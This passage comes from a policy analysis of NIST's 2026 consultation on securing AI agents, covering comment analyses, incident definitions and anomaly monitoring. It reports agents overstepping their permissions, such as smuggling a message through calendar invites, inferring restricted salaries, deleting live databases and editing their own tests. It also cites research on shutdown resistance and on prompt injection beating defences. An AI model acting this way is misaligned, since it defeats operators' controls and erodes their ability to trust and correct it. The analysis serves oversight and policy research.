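| Sends the police a false tip | Perhaps integrity | Doubtful |
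| Encourages a distressed user to harm himself | None | No |

The wording can therefore cover some early steps towards loss of control, as long as the commenter describes them as damage to a system. NIST did not use the phrase "loss of control". It mentioned catastrophic harm to public safety, but its examples were chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

A small group called The Box Commons objected to the restriction. Its *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* pointed out that encrypted memory and a zero-trust architecture, in which a network checks every request for access, don't stop an agent from coaching a user to suicide. This is a fair criticism of any guidance that claims to cover all the harm agents do, but it has less force against a request that was openly about security, unless NIST never addresses the other harms.

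CAISI also restricted the scope by asking only about agents that make lasting changes outside themselves. This excluded ordinary chatbots, along with much of the evidence about models that flatter or mislead the people they talk to. NIST's press announcement, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, is a little looser than the formal notice and describes the risk as models harming security even without adversarial inputs.

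The words "misaligned", "uncompromised" and "specification gaming" do not appear after the background section. The questions instead use "threats, risks, or vulnerabilities" more than a dozen times, often followed by "affecting" or "facing" and then "AI agent systems". Question 1(a), for example, asks which of these are "currently affecting AI agent systems". A respondent who takes this wording literally will write about what can happen to an agent and leave out what an agent might do by itself.

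A few questions are easier to answer with misalignment in mind:

- Question 2(a) asks about human approval for consequential actions, among other controls.
- Question 2(e) asks whether some existing cybersecurity practices might be inappropriate for agents.
- Question 4(b) asks how well people can reverse an agent's "unwanted actions or trajectories", and an action can be unwanted whoever caused it.
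- Question 5(e) asks what fields outside AI and cybersecurity could contribute.

NIST listed nine questions that people with little time should answer first, including 2(a), 2(e) and 4(b) but not 5(e). *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a roundup of the comments for the Technology Policy Institute, lists the questions that each of about 70 filings addressed. About twenty filers specifically addressed 4(b) and only five addressed 5(e), although many others replied to the fifth group of questions as a whole. NIST's list may have contributed to this difference, but companies that sell agents might have preferred to write about undoing mistakes anyway.

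### Who replied, and what they wanted

More than 930 organisations and individuals commented, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Wallsten and Oh Lam count over 80 comments as substantive. Their list is mostly companies and trade associations: model developers such as OpenAI and Google, cloud providers, banks, defence contractors, consultancies, and many firms that sell security products. Four of the listed comments come from university groups. Think tanks also commented, some using security specialists. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' team, for instance, included the chief technologist of its cyber centre (Siskind, Shea and Chernin (2026), in *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*).

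The most common request was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks. Amazon, Microsoft and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), among others, asked for "overlays" or "profiles", which select entries from a general catalogue, such as NIST's catalogue of security controls, and adapt them to one kind of system. An overlay is quicker to write than a new framework, and companies that already follow the catalogue can adopt it with little extra work. But it starts from the risks the catalogue was written to address. NIST can adapt an existing control on access permissions to agents, whereas someone would have to write a test for specification gaming more or less from scratch.

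Commenters also broadly agreed that the biggest threat was prompt injection through web pages and other material that an agent reads. CSET and the Foundation for American Innovation cited research in which attackers who adapted to a model's defences got past them more than 90% of the time. Several commenters, including Perplexity and the industry body Frontier Model Forum, concluded that developers can't rely on the model to refuse injected instructions. They wanted at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model.

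If an accounting agent reads an invoice containing a hidden instruction to pay a stranger, a program outside the model could compare the account number with a list of approved suppliers and block the payment. This check doesn't depend on why the agent tried to pay, so it would work equally well if nobody had tampered with the agent and it had found a bad way to clear its backlog. Much of the protection that commenters requested against attackers would therefore also work against misaligned agents, even where the commenters didn't consider misalignment.

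A rule helps only if somebody thinks of it in advance. A spending limit would stop the agent Docusign described, which renews a million-dollar contract without any checkpoint. That kind of limit would not catch an agent that writes misleading progress reports, because writing reports is its job.

Some commenters described risks that don't involve attackers but didn't call them misalignment. BSA, a software trade group, named four threats it considered unique to agents. According to Cybersecurity Dive, only one, the poisoning of an agent's long-term memory, clearly involved hackers. The others were that agents act autonomously in the real world, that they switch between tools in ways fixed policies can't easily follow, and that their behaviour varies too much for rule-based controls. If BSA is right about the last of these, fixed rules outside the model may not be enough to control agents.

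Commercial interests probably influenced the recommendations. Wallsten and Oh Lam note that many commenters wanted NIST to treat agents as identities with verifiable credentials, and that several of them promoted their own systems as the foundation. A company that sells identity checks has a reason to describe the risks of agents as an identity problem. Wallsten and Oh Lam think the market is too fragmented for one company to dictate the framework, but they expect whichever design NIST chooses to become hard to replace. Courts may treat a voluntary standard as the measure of reasonable care, and insurers and government buyers may require it. If so, a risk that NIST leaves out could also be missing from contracts and insurance questionnaires.

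### How much misalignment reached the summaries

NIST published its own account of the replies in May 2026 as AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). According to the abstract, commenters widely agreed that agents present new security threats, that these threats are holding back adoption, and that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

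The abstract does not mention misalignment. It says the consultation asked about "the security threats facing AI agents", which is closer to the wording of the questions than to the background section's mention of uncompromised models. Peter Cihon, one of the report's five authors, was also the contact for questions about the request, so the difference was not due to new staff misreading it. The abstract also omits prompt injection, the most prominent threat in the comments, so the omission of misalignment is very weak evidence about how much attention NIST's staff paid to it.

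The roundup is somewhat better evidence. Wallsten and Oh Lam twice repeat NIST's description of uncompromised models with misaligned objectives when they introduce the consultation. None of their ten takeaways uses the word "misaligned", although they do mention "Data Nutrition Labels" and signatures that resist quantum computers. The closest takeaway reports that Anthropic and Microsoft consider existing incident definitions unsuitable for an authorised agent that causes harm.

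However, the roundup covers only some of the submissions. It omits one from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which cited research on AI models that resist shutdown and organised its answers under NIST's own headings. At least one advocacy group therefore raised a concern about control while answering questions about security. The number of others that did the same is unclear, and a reader who relied on the roundup would probably underestimate it.

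### The Princeton comment

In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), five researchers gave the most detailed answer in the roundup's list to the part about uncompromised models. They predicted that most commenters would concentrate on attacks and backdoors, and argued that an agent "need not be misaligned to pose a threat", because it can do serious damage merely by being unreliable.

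They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in more than 500 benchmark runs, and measured four things:

- *Consistency* is whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- *Robustness* is whether it copes with faults, altered data formats and reworded instructions.
- *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.
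- *Safety* is how often it breaks explicit constraints, and how bad the consequences are.

They ran each task five times, because a single success may be luck. Suppose two agents each complete 90% of their tasks. One always fails at the same tenth of them, so it succeeds five times out of five on the rest. The other has a 10% chance of failing on every attempt at any task, so it succeeds five times in a row on only 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of them. A company can keep the first agent away from the tasks it can't do, but it can't predict which tasks the second will fail.

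The researchers found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 but reliability improved only slightly. Larger models were sometimes less consistent than smaller ones, apparently because they had more ways to approach a task. The researchers suggested that agents working alone in critical infrastructure would need to be 99.9% to 99.999% reliable, and judged in March 2026 that none came close.

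The researchers connected their submission to security with the example of an airline's agent that grants a refund on three of five identical attempts. They called this a vulnerability because the agent enforces the airline's policy inconsistently. This looks like expression, since a concern from safety engineering entered an official record under a security heading. Asking about other fields also helped, because question 5(e) let the researchers recommend practices from aviation, such as certifying systems before use and collecting anonymous reports of failures.

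But better reliability testing might not reveal misalignment. An agent that cheats on its task in the same way every time would score very well on consistency, and it might be well calibrated about whether its cheating will succeed. Only the safety measure would detect the cheating, and only if the testers had specified a constraint against that kind of cheating. If NIST adopted the Princeton proposal as its whole response to the risk from uncompromised models, it would have a useful test for erratic agents, but the test would be rather poor at identifying agents that reliably pursue the wrong goal.

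### Safety in the 2025 comments

Most people who responded to the White House's 2025 consultation on AI wrote about copyright rather than security or misalignment. *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by the US think tank IFP, found that individuals sent about 93% of the submissions and that about 95% of individuals' submissions concerned copyright. Many were worried about artists. Over 90% of the individual submissions were very short and had little policy content.

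IFP therefore looked more closely at 721 submissions from organisations, using AI to extract 4,784 recommendations and tag them by topic. Infrastructure came up in 1,129 recommendations (24%) and security in 721 (15%); the match with the number of organisations is a coincidence. IFP tagged 605 recommendations (13%) as about evidence of risks, such as standard tests for dangerous behaviour, reports of malfunctions, and research on how models work internally. Developers of the most advanced models tended to avoid this topic.

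The 13% is the closest thing in IFP's analysis to a measure of concern about misalignment, but it is a loose measure because the same category would include a proposal to test models for help with bioweapons. The security recommendations don't measure that concern either, since they included protecting model weights from theft and using AI to find software flaws.

In *The People Have Spoken*, Harvard researchers Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) sorted the comments by outlook instead of topic. They had an AI model give each comment up to two of six labels, such as "Accelerationist" or "National Security Hawk". "Safety Advocates" prioritized long-term and catastrophic risks and wanted alignment and safeguards. Removing 485 comments as frivolous, off-topic or vague left 9,583. The researchers described the Safety Advocates as a small but tightly knit group, and found that industry largely did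 not advocate for safety, with Anthropic the notable exception.

The labels are approximate. In a trial, two AI models assigned the same outlook about 85% of the time. The instructions also listed "containment" as typical of both Safety Advocates and National Security Hawks, and "human oversight" as typical of a third group, the "Responsible AI Advocates". A company that wanted people to approve an agent's actions could easily have received a label other than Safety Advocate.

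Carvão and colleagues quote two companies from the group they call Safety Advocates, Anthropic and Intel. Anthropic asked the government to test models for capabilities relevant to national security and to help laboratories guard against "adversarial misuse". It also warned about model theft. Intel recommended secure hardware and ways to trace where components and data come from. These proposals address misuse, theft and tampering, so the most prominent safety advocates in industry used the language of security even though the White House had not required it.

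Neither analysis gives a separate figure for misalignment or loss of control, but someone could still produce one because the comments are public. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) provides a method for cleaning the text and uses topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to map what different kinds of commenters wrote about.

### The question, the commenters or the year

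The 2025 comments included civil rights, democracy and catastrophic risk, while the roundup of the 2026 comments is largely about prompt injection and credentials. This is roughly the difference we would expect if security vocabulary crowded out other concerns, but much of it may come from who replied. CAISI particularly invited developers, companies that deploy agents, and computer security researchers, who were unlikely to write mainly about democracy.

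The published lists give some idea of how much the commenters changed between 2025 and 2026. Carvão and colleagues read 45 of the 2025 submissions closely. Fourteen of the organisations that wrote them also appear in the 2026 roundup, including nine of the sixteen large technology companies but none of the eleven universities, advocacy groups and think tanks. The roundup's list is incomplete, so some of the eleven may have commented in 2026, but the gaps in the list probably don't explain all eleven absences.

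The narrow question may have caused this change. An advocacy group that saw "security" in the title might reasonably have decided to spend its time elsewhere. If so, the word reduced attention to some subjects by discouraging the people who care about them from responding, without changing what anyone else wrote. But these groups may also have had little interest in AI agents, in which case they would have ignored a request about the "safety" of agents too.

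Comparing the same organisation's comments across the two years removes this problem. In response to the open question in 2025, Anthropic emphasised national security tests, export controls and theft. In response to the security question in 2026, it raised the problem of authorised agents causing harm, which is much closer to misalignment. Microsoft emphasised public trust and classified cloud services in 2025, then raised the same problem with incident definitions in 2026. At least these two companies wrote more about misbehaving agents when asked about security than when asked the open question.

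Another possible explanation is that agents had become more important by 2026. The outage that Amazon employees blamed on the coding agent Kiro happened between the two consultations, and companies tend to write about problems they have started to encounter. Anthropic may also have chosen its topics in 2025 to suit a new administration whose stated goal was dominance. Two companies are too few to separate these explanations, but a researcher could read all fourteen pairs of submissions and count the passages on agents that misbehave without an attacker. If companies that wrote about such behaviour in 2025 dropped the subject in 2026, the case for crowding out would be much stronger.

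The evidence so far seems slightly stronger against a simple version of crowding out than for it. The security request explicitly invited comments on misaligned models, and some commenters discussed them. But the request may have narrowed the range of people who replied, and encouraged those who did to treat misalignment as a source of damage to computer systems.

### Whether officials act on comments

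Even a well-argued comment may have no effect. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined how the governments of Australia, Colombia and the United States publicised consultations on AI, who replied, and whether officials showed that they had used the replies. The US case was a 2024 request for comment on AI models whose weights anyone can download. It drew 326 comments, which the agency's final report acknowledged without showing how they had influenced it. Colombia published its final plan six days after comments closed, with the same structure and content as the draft.

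Aaronson and Moreno concluded that none of the three governments was responsive. That seems a little harsh on Australia, which published a response linking public concerns to specific measures, including a temporary expert group. Their method also relies on what governments disclose, so it would miss a change that an official made because of a comment but didn't report.

Research on formal rulemaking is more mixed. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) reviews studies by Yackee and colleagues, which found that agencies respond to comments and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. It also describes Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of the times agencies cited comments, they did not change the binding text. Love thinks agencies often cite comments to protect themselves in court. An agency writing voluntary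 guidance after a request for information has less need to cite comments.

Tran and colleagues analysed 2,664 comments from 40 federal consultations on AI. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses introduced less evidence overall, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. This matters for misalignment because much of what is known about it comes from research papers. If universities and civil society groups don't respond to a security consultation, officials may lose their research as well as their opinions. In a survey of 115 former regulators at the Environmental Protection Agency, respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations, so officials may want the research they would lose.

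The Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, also reflected officials' own ideas. The privacy association IAPP compared it with 755 comments from organisations and found that many of them had asked for guardrails on high-risk uses of AI, which the plan did not provide. The plan gave high priority to preventing "woke AI", which only a few organisations had mentioned. It also called for investment in understanding how AI systems work so that people can control them better, even though Safety Advocates were a small minority of commenters.

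## Incident definitions that assume an attacker

Anthropic and Microsoft both argued in their replies to CAISI's 2026 request that the official definition of a security incident does not suit AI agents. Security teams use this definition to decide what to record, investigate and report. If an agent's misbehavior falls outside it, that misbehavior may never appear in the records officials consult when they next revise their guidance.

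### The two limbs of the definition

Congress defined an incident in a 2014 law on the security of federal computer systems, now in the U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions*. An incident is an occurrence that meets either of two conditions, which lawyers call limbs:

1. It "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," one of the CIA properties (integrity, confidentiality or availability) of information or of an information system.
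2. It "constitutes a violation or imminent threat of violation" of any of four things: law, security policies, security procedures, or acceptable use policies.

An acceptable use policy is an organisation's rules about what people may do with its computers, such as a ban on installing games.

Neither part of the definition mentions an attacker. The words "without lawful authority" in the first part separate sabotage from ordinary work. An engineer who takes a server offline to repair it makes it unavailable, but she has the authority to do so. The second part has no such phrase and doesn't require any harm to data, so an employee who plugs in a forbidden memory stick has caused an incident even if the stick is empty. Both parts also cover imminent threats, so they could apply to an AI agent that somebody stops just before it wipes a disk.

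The definition affects federal agencies because the same law lets the Secretary of Homeland Security set requirements for how they report incidents. The department's contracting rules repeat both parts of the definition in *3004.470-2 Definitions*. If an AI agent's misbehaviour fits the definition, it can therefore fall under an existing duty, the highest of the four levels of attention, even if nobody in Congress had AI in mind.

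Some federal teams have used looser definitions. *Security incidents*, from the handbook of the government software team 18F, omits the words "without lawful authority". Another team's *Incident Response Guide* follows an older edition of NIST's advice, which counted only violations of policies and standard practices as incidents, and calls this definition "deliberately broad". A responder using either text would not have to work out whether an agent had lawful authority.

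### Anthropic's argument

CAISI's first question asked which security risks are unique to agents. Anthropic (2026) replied that NIST's frameworks for securing AI recognise two sources of harm: outsiders who attack an AI system, and people who deliberately misuse one. According to Anthropic, NIST had no category for an agent that works properly, that nobody has tampered with, and that does harm while staying within its permissions. It gave three cases:

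- A user asks an agent to delete last month's emails and a particular person's emails. The user means only the emails that are in both groups, but the agent deletes every email in either.
- An agent has access to a user's calendar but not to email. It passes on a message anyway, by typing it into the description of a one-on-one meeting invitation.
- An agent has no access to the human resources system. It works out what employees earn by comparing budgets with published information and with job offer letters saved on a shared drive.

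All three agents pursue the user's goal by a route the user never meant to allow. Anthropic pointed out that the ability to find such routes also makes agents useful. It then argued that the statutory definition fails for two reasons. First, the agent arguably has lawful authority, since it used calendar access that the user had granted. Second, the harm is often something the agent does in the world, whereas the CIA triad describes the state of data.

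This argument addresses only the first part of the definition. Anthropic described the definition as centred on events that threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability without lawful authority, and did not discuss violations of law or policy.

The three cases are also milder than misalignment can be. The agents misunderstand a request or overstep a boundary, but they are trying to do what the user asked. Anthropic goes on to describe a different failure, in which a system holds valid credentials and "simply pursues the wrong goal". Training an agent to ask questions when it is unsure, as Anthropic says it does with Claude, would probably help with the ambiguous email request. It would help much less with an agent that knows what the user wants and does something else.

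### The three cases under the first limb

Suppose a user wants to delete the 15 emails they received from Bob last month, but the agent deletes every email from last month and every email from Bob. If the user received 1,000 emails last month and has 200 from Bob, the agent deletes 1,000 + 200 − 15 = 1,185 emails, including 1,170 that the user wanted to keep. Under the statute, integrity includes protection against the improper destruction of information, and availability means timely and reliable access to it. Losing 1,170 emails damages both. The triad therefore fits this case well, although Anthropic wrote that neither the triad nor the authority test fits its cases.

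Whether the deletion is an incident under the first limb depends on what "lawful authority" means. The agent had permission to delete emails and arguably had an instruction to delete these. "Delete last month's emails and Bob's emails" literally asks for both groups, and a new human assistant might have made the same mistake, though Anthropic says its cases are not user errors. The deletion is an incident if authority extends only as far as the user's wishes, but not if authority means permission. The statute's list of definitions doesn't settle which meaning applies, so a security team would have to choose.

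The calendar message fits the first part of the definition worst. The agent destroys nothing, the calendar still works, and if the message is harmless, nobody learns anything they shouldn't. A lawyer could argue that the agent tampered with the invitation, or that the recipient will wrongly believe the user wrote it, since the statute defines integrity to include authenticity, but both arguments seem strained.

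The salary case may have been a breach of confidentiality, though Anthropic sees none "in the technical sense" because the agent was allowed to read every document it used. The statute defines confidentiality as preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, including ways of protecting personal privacy, which covers more than file permissions. If the company kept the agent out of the human resources system to keep salaries private, the agent defeated that restriction without opening a forbidden file. A breach is much harder to find if the company only wanted to stop the agent from editing personnel records.

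NIST had already described this kind of harm. Its generative AI profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI 600-1, 2024), warns that models may infer sensitive data by "stitching together information from disparate sources". But NIST listed this as a privacy risk, and a security team can't determine from that listing whether to declare an incident.

### What an acceptable use policy would have to include

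The second limb could cover all three cases, but only if the organisation has suitable rules. Acceptable use policies normally address employees, so the organisation would first have to apply its policy to agents and make a named person responsible for each one. It would then need clauses like these:

| Case | Clause that would make it a violation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Email deletion | Before deleting more than 20 items, an agent must show the user a list and wait for approval. | It slows down routine clean-ups, and users may approve the list without reading it. |
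| Calendar message | An agent must not use one tool to do something that its operator has blocked in another. | Someone has to recognise that editing an invitation can amount to sending a message. |
| Salary inference | An agent must not work out information that its operator has restricted. | A budgeting agent may need to estimate pay, and an inference may leave no trace in the logs. |

The calendar case needs the least new drafting because many policies already forbid users to get around security controls, and withholding email access is one. It is therefore probably the best fit for the second limb, despite being the worst fit for the first. The reference to "law" could also cover some events without a new clause. For example, an agent that deleted official emails at a federal agency might break the rules on keeping government records.

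An organisation could instead write a single clause forbidding agents to act against their users' intentions. This would cover all three cases, but it would also turn every misunderstood request into a security incident, and staff would soon stop reporting them. Anthropic acknowledged that whether an agent's behaviour counts as a failure often depends on the deployment, what the user wanted and what happened next, which no definition can specify in advance. The clauses in the table avoid this problem by describing actions rather than intentions. But they work only for routes that somebody has foreseen, and Anthropic is worried about agents that find routes nobody foresaw.

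Organisations would also write different policies, so the same deletion could be an incident at one bank and not at another. A national count of incidents would then partly measure how carefully companies draft their rules. Even where the second limb applies, an agent that smuggles a message past a restriction would violate policy in the same sense as an employee who installs a game. Anthropic was wrong to imply that the statute can't cover its cases, but it had a good reason to ask for more precise terms.

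### What NIST's documents leave out

Anthropic also argued that the gap appears throughout NIST's guidance, and cited five documents. Its descriptions of them are mostly accurate, but some of the documents support the argument better than others.

NIST's guide to incident response, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), is the most relevant. It quotes both parts of the statutory definition, then lists seven examples, such as deploying ransomware, phishing for passwords and tampering with a vendor's software. All seven are attacks rather than accidents. The guide also advises responders to sort incidents by type, and its sample types are data breach, ransomware, account takeover and denial of service. None of these fits the calendar message, so a responder who declared an incident over it would have to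 create a new type.

But the guide is less restrictive than its examples. It recommends watching for "deviations from expected activity" as well as unauthorised activity, and it tells organisations to declare an incident when an event meets criteria they have defined. A company could add misbehaving agents to its criteria without waiting for NIST or Congress. The assumption of an attacker comes more from the guide's examples and sample types than from its definition, and NIST can change the examples and types much more easily than Congress can amend a statute.

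*Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) has a narrower scope, covering attacks against machine learning and excluding design and implementation flaws that cause failures without an adversary. This limit is sensible for a catalogue of attacks, but the catalogue includes an entry called "Misaligned Outputs" under violations of integrity. A security engineer who first saw the term there could easily conclude that misalignment is something attackers cause.

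In a presentation, Vassilev divided AI risks into adversarial ones and "inherent" ones, such as errors and hallucinations. For the inherent risks, his slide refers to other standards, including SP 800-218A, NIST's guide to secure software development for AI. But according to the scope note that Anthropic quotes, SP 800-218A excludes the deployment and operation of AI systems, so it doesn't cover deployed agents. The exclusion still proves less than Anthropic suggests, because misalignment can arise during training, and a development guide could cover it there.

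The fourth document, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), was a draft for a second round of public comment. Its title limits it to misuse, and Anthropic quotes a footnote that also excludes "accidental AI harms to public safety".

None of these exclusions is good evidence of crowding out, because a document about attacks has to leave out accidents, and Anthropic called each decision reasonable. The more serious problem is that NIST had a document for attacks and a draft for misuse but, if Anthropic is right, nothing comparable for agents that go wrong on their own. The generative AI profile might have partly filled this gap, since an early draft mentioned misalignment.

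### Why misalignment disappeared from the generative AI profile

NIST published the draft of AI 600-1 on 29 April 2024, according to Holistic AI's *NIST AI RMF Generative AI Use Case Profiles*. The draft had a category called "Human-AI Configuration", about how people and AI systems work together. As Anthropic quotes it, this category included "misalignment or mis-specification of goals and/or desired outcomes", along with deceptive behaviour by AI systems. The final version, published in July, dropped misalignment from the definition, as Anthropic points out. The category now covers people who treat an AI system as human, avoid it unnecessarily, rely on it too much or become emotionally attached to it.

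The closest NIST came to giving an official reason was a general statement about scope. In the final version, it limited the profile to risks with existing empirical evidence and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. In mid-2024, staff could plausibly have counted misalignment among those speculative risks.

But NIST did not apply this standard evenly. It kept the risk that AI would help people make chemical or biological weapons, although it introduced that risk with the words "In the future" and cited research in which models gave attack planners little more help than a search engine. There was also some evidence of misaligned behaviour in systems already in use, such as chatbots that tell users what they probably want to hear.

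That example comes from *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation concerned with AI that surpasses human intelligence. MIRI asked NIST to give misalignment its own category, partly because it can arise without any interaction with people. It also proposed a glossary definition and several tests, including a security exercise that treats the AI system itself as the adversary. If NIST had accepted all this, misalignment would have reached the third level of attention, where a risk has a test or control.

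MIRI's comment suggests another explanation for the removal. MIRI proposed limiting "Human-AI Configuration" to algorithmic aversion, over-reliance, inappropriate anthropomorphism and emotional entanglement, which are essentially the problems in NIST's final version. NIST's staff may have agreed that misalignment was in the wrong category, removed it, and then decided not to create a new category for it. In that case, MIRI accidentally helped to remove misalignment even though it wanted the problem to get more attention.

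The match is fairly weak evidence, because MIRI may have made its list by deleting items from the draft, and NIST could have made the same deletions for its own reasons. MIRI had also conceded that current systems lacked many of the capabilities that would make misalignment a serious danger. Staff looking for speculative risks to cut could have cited this concession against MIRI.

Neither explanation involves a cybersecurity concept. Information security was one of twelve risks in the final profile, and nothing suggests it replaced misalignment. The category's remaining text concerns over-reliance and emotional attachment, not hackers. The change also came before the political decisions of 2025. NIST paid less attention to misalignment in the final version, but the evidence that security vocabulary was the cause is weak. The decision to keep weapons on the list fits the national-security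 explanation somewhat better.

NIST allowed for adding risks as evidence accumulated. Coding agents have since deleted live databases with no attacker involved, so the evidence requirement would be a much weaker reason to leave misalignment out of a revised profile.

### Whether the definition should depend on the cause

Wallsten and Oh Lam report a similar complaint from Microsoft, which is evidence that the problem is not peculiar to one company's view of AI risk. But Anthropic and Microsoft both sell agents, and the choice of terms could affect who is blamed when an agent fails. Anthropic described its cases as failures "where nothing malfunctioned", while a customer who lost 1,170 emails might call the agent defective.

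The Box Commons, in its *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035*, called NIST's security framing "dangerously incomplete". It asked NIST to recognise "behavioral misalignment" as a separate class of threat and to write a companion profile about it. The group's definition covers any agent that harms people without outside interference, even one that works exactly as designed. This would include a companion chatbot built to keep lonely users talking. Such a chatbot may be harmful, but it is not misaligned in the usual sense, because it does what its developer intended.

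The first part of the statute hardly applies to a case like this, since no information is at risk. The second part might, because it counts a violation of "law" as an incident, and the Box Commons points out that a California law requires companion chatbots to have procedures for detecting users in crisis. Few people would read a statute about federal information security so broadly, and the group wanted new standards rather than a generous reading of old ones. It also stood to gain from the standards it proposed, because it was setting itself up as a trade association that would develop credentials for behavioural safety.

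An incident definition that doesn't depend on whether an attacker was involved has a practical advantage. Agents often save notes for later use. Anthropic describes how an agent can save a mistaken inference in its memory and treat it as settled from then on. An attacker can also plant a false note in that memory. When the agent acts on the note, perhaps weeks later, the two failures look the same, and whatever the agent originally read may be gone. A responder who had to identify an attacker before declaring an incident would lose time while the agent kept running.

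Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) make a related point in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A failing agent's output may be only subtly wrong, which makes it harder to tell whether anyone has compromised the agent. They recommend that people review an agent's actions at regular intervals to catch "misalignment or compromise", and the reviewer doesn't need to know which of the two has occurred. The second limb of the statute has the same advantage, since a responder can establish that an agent broke a rule before finding out why.

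The cause matters once the response begins. After an attack, responders revoke the stolen credentials, look for other places the intruder has reached and restore a clean copy of the agent. If nobody tampered with the agent, the clean copy may do the same thing, and so may every other copy of the model the organisation is running.

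## Intrusion detection: looking for abnormal behaviour

Someone has to notice that an agent is misbehaving before anyone can respond. Security teams have long automated much of this work through *intrusion detection*, which means monitoring a system for known signs of attack or for departures from normal activity. Despite the name, some of the methods work without an intruder. Many commenters who replied to CAISI's 2026 request wanted companies to monitor AI agents in much the same way.

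### Signatures and baselines

In *signature detection*, software searches a computer's logs for patterns that known attacks leave behind, such as twenty failed attempts to log in as an administrator within a minute. An analyst can usually tell what an alarm means, but the software misses any attack that isn't on its list.

*Anomaly detection* starts from normal behaviour instead. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning published an influential general model of it in 1987. Her system reads audit records, which show who did what to which file or program, and when. It builds a profile of each user's habits, compares new records with the profile, reports anything unusual and updates the profile. Suppose a clerk opens an average of 40 customer files a day, with a standard deviation of 10. A detector with a threshold of four standard deviations would raise an alarm if the clerk opened more than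 80. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/4² of days, or about 6%, can be that far from the average, however irregular the clerk's habits are.

Denning designed the model to work for any type of intrusion, and she expected it to catch some people with valid accounts. For example, a user piecing together confidential facts from a database might retrieve more records than usual. Anthropic's case of an agent working out salaries from documents it is allowed to read is very similar. Vaccaro's *Detection of Anomalous Computer Session Activity*, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, also lists "serious human errors" among the possible causes of an anomaly. An agent that wipes a database by mistake is similar to an employee who does so.

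NIST's official wording is narrower than these methods. Its Cybersecurity Framework defines the "Detect" function this way: "Possible cybersecurity attacks and compromises are found and analyzed" (quoted in *Why Detection?*, a blog post by Zenity, which sells security for AI agents). NIST's question 3(a) asked how to detect "security incidents" after deployment, so a literal answer would depend on the definition of an incident that Anthropic and Microsoft found unsuitable.

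By the end of the 1990s, most intrusion detection tools relied on signatures of known attacks. Engineers can also write signatures for misaligned behaviour once they have seen it. For example, a rule could flag any coding agent that edits the tests its code is supposed to pass. Engineers need a baseline of normal behaviour to detect misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.

### What the commenters wanted to monitor

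In their roundup of the comments, Wallsten and Oh Lam describe continuous monitoring as "essential but immature". They report that Partnership on AI, Splunk and CSET considered the standards for logging and observability underdeveloped. A system is *observable* if people can work out what it is doing from the records it produces.

Elastic, which sells log-search software, proposed an "Agentic SOC", or security operations centre, where analysts watch for alarms and investigate them. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Elastic's version "baselines behavior, isolates suspicious agents, and rolls back before cascade". This is essentially Denning's model with agents in place of users, plus an automatic response. An uncompromised agent could also set off the alarm, since its behaviour can depart from the baseline without an attacker.

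Elastic may not have had such agents in mind, however. *How SLED can win the cybersecurity race with agentic AI*, its post for state and local governments and schools, describes an "agentic SOC" as one in which AI agents help the analysts. *Why 2026 is the year to upgrade to an agentic AI SOC*, also from Elastic, warns of agents "being exploited by attackers" and recommends testing them for weaknesses such as prompt injection. Both posts are marketing for security buyers, so they are only weak evidence of what Elastic meant in its comment.

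Splunk's marketing is less tied to attackers. In a post about the purchase of Galileo, which makes monitoring tools for agents, by Splunk's parent company Cisco, Splunk promises controls that intervene "when agent behavior diverges from intent". Read literally, this includes agents that nobody has tampered with. The roundup attributes only the general complaint about standards to CSET, and that complaint could apply equally to hijacked and uncompromised agents.

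Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, had already published a fuller proposal. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* calls for automated systems that "track agent behavior as it unfolds", flag anomalies, and either stop the agent or alert a person. The failures it discusses include failing to meet a user's goals, which can happen without anyone compromising the agent. It recommends basing the amount of monitoring on how much harm the agent could do, whether anyone could reverse that harm, and what the agent's design allows it to do. An agent that makes payments would need much more monitoring than one that schedules meetings. Peter Cihon, who co-wrote the report while at GitHub, was later the contact for CAISI's request, so the idea of monitoring for failures that involve no attacker was probably familiar inside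 CAISI.

The clearest statement of this approach is in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation. It proposes detecting when an agent's behaviour "diverges from its authorized purpose", even if the agent has valid credentials and legitimately granted permissions. It also proposes a standard format for reporting near misses, including attempts that a control blocked. If an agent tries to delete a live database and a rule stops it, there is no damage to report, but the attempt is still evidence of what the agent is prone to do.

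If NIST adopted the proposals from Partnership on AI or the Foundation for American Innovation, misalignment would reach the third level of attention, where a risk has a control, even if the guidance never named misalignment.

Any such control would need better records than companies have now. Partnership on AI found in *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* that the software frameworks for building agents do not consistently produce the records needed to monitor those agents. In a March report on monitoring deployed AI systems, NIST (2026) noted repeated calls for more guidance on methods.

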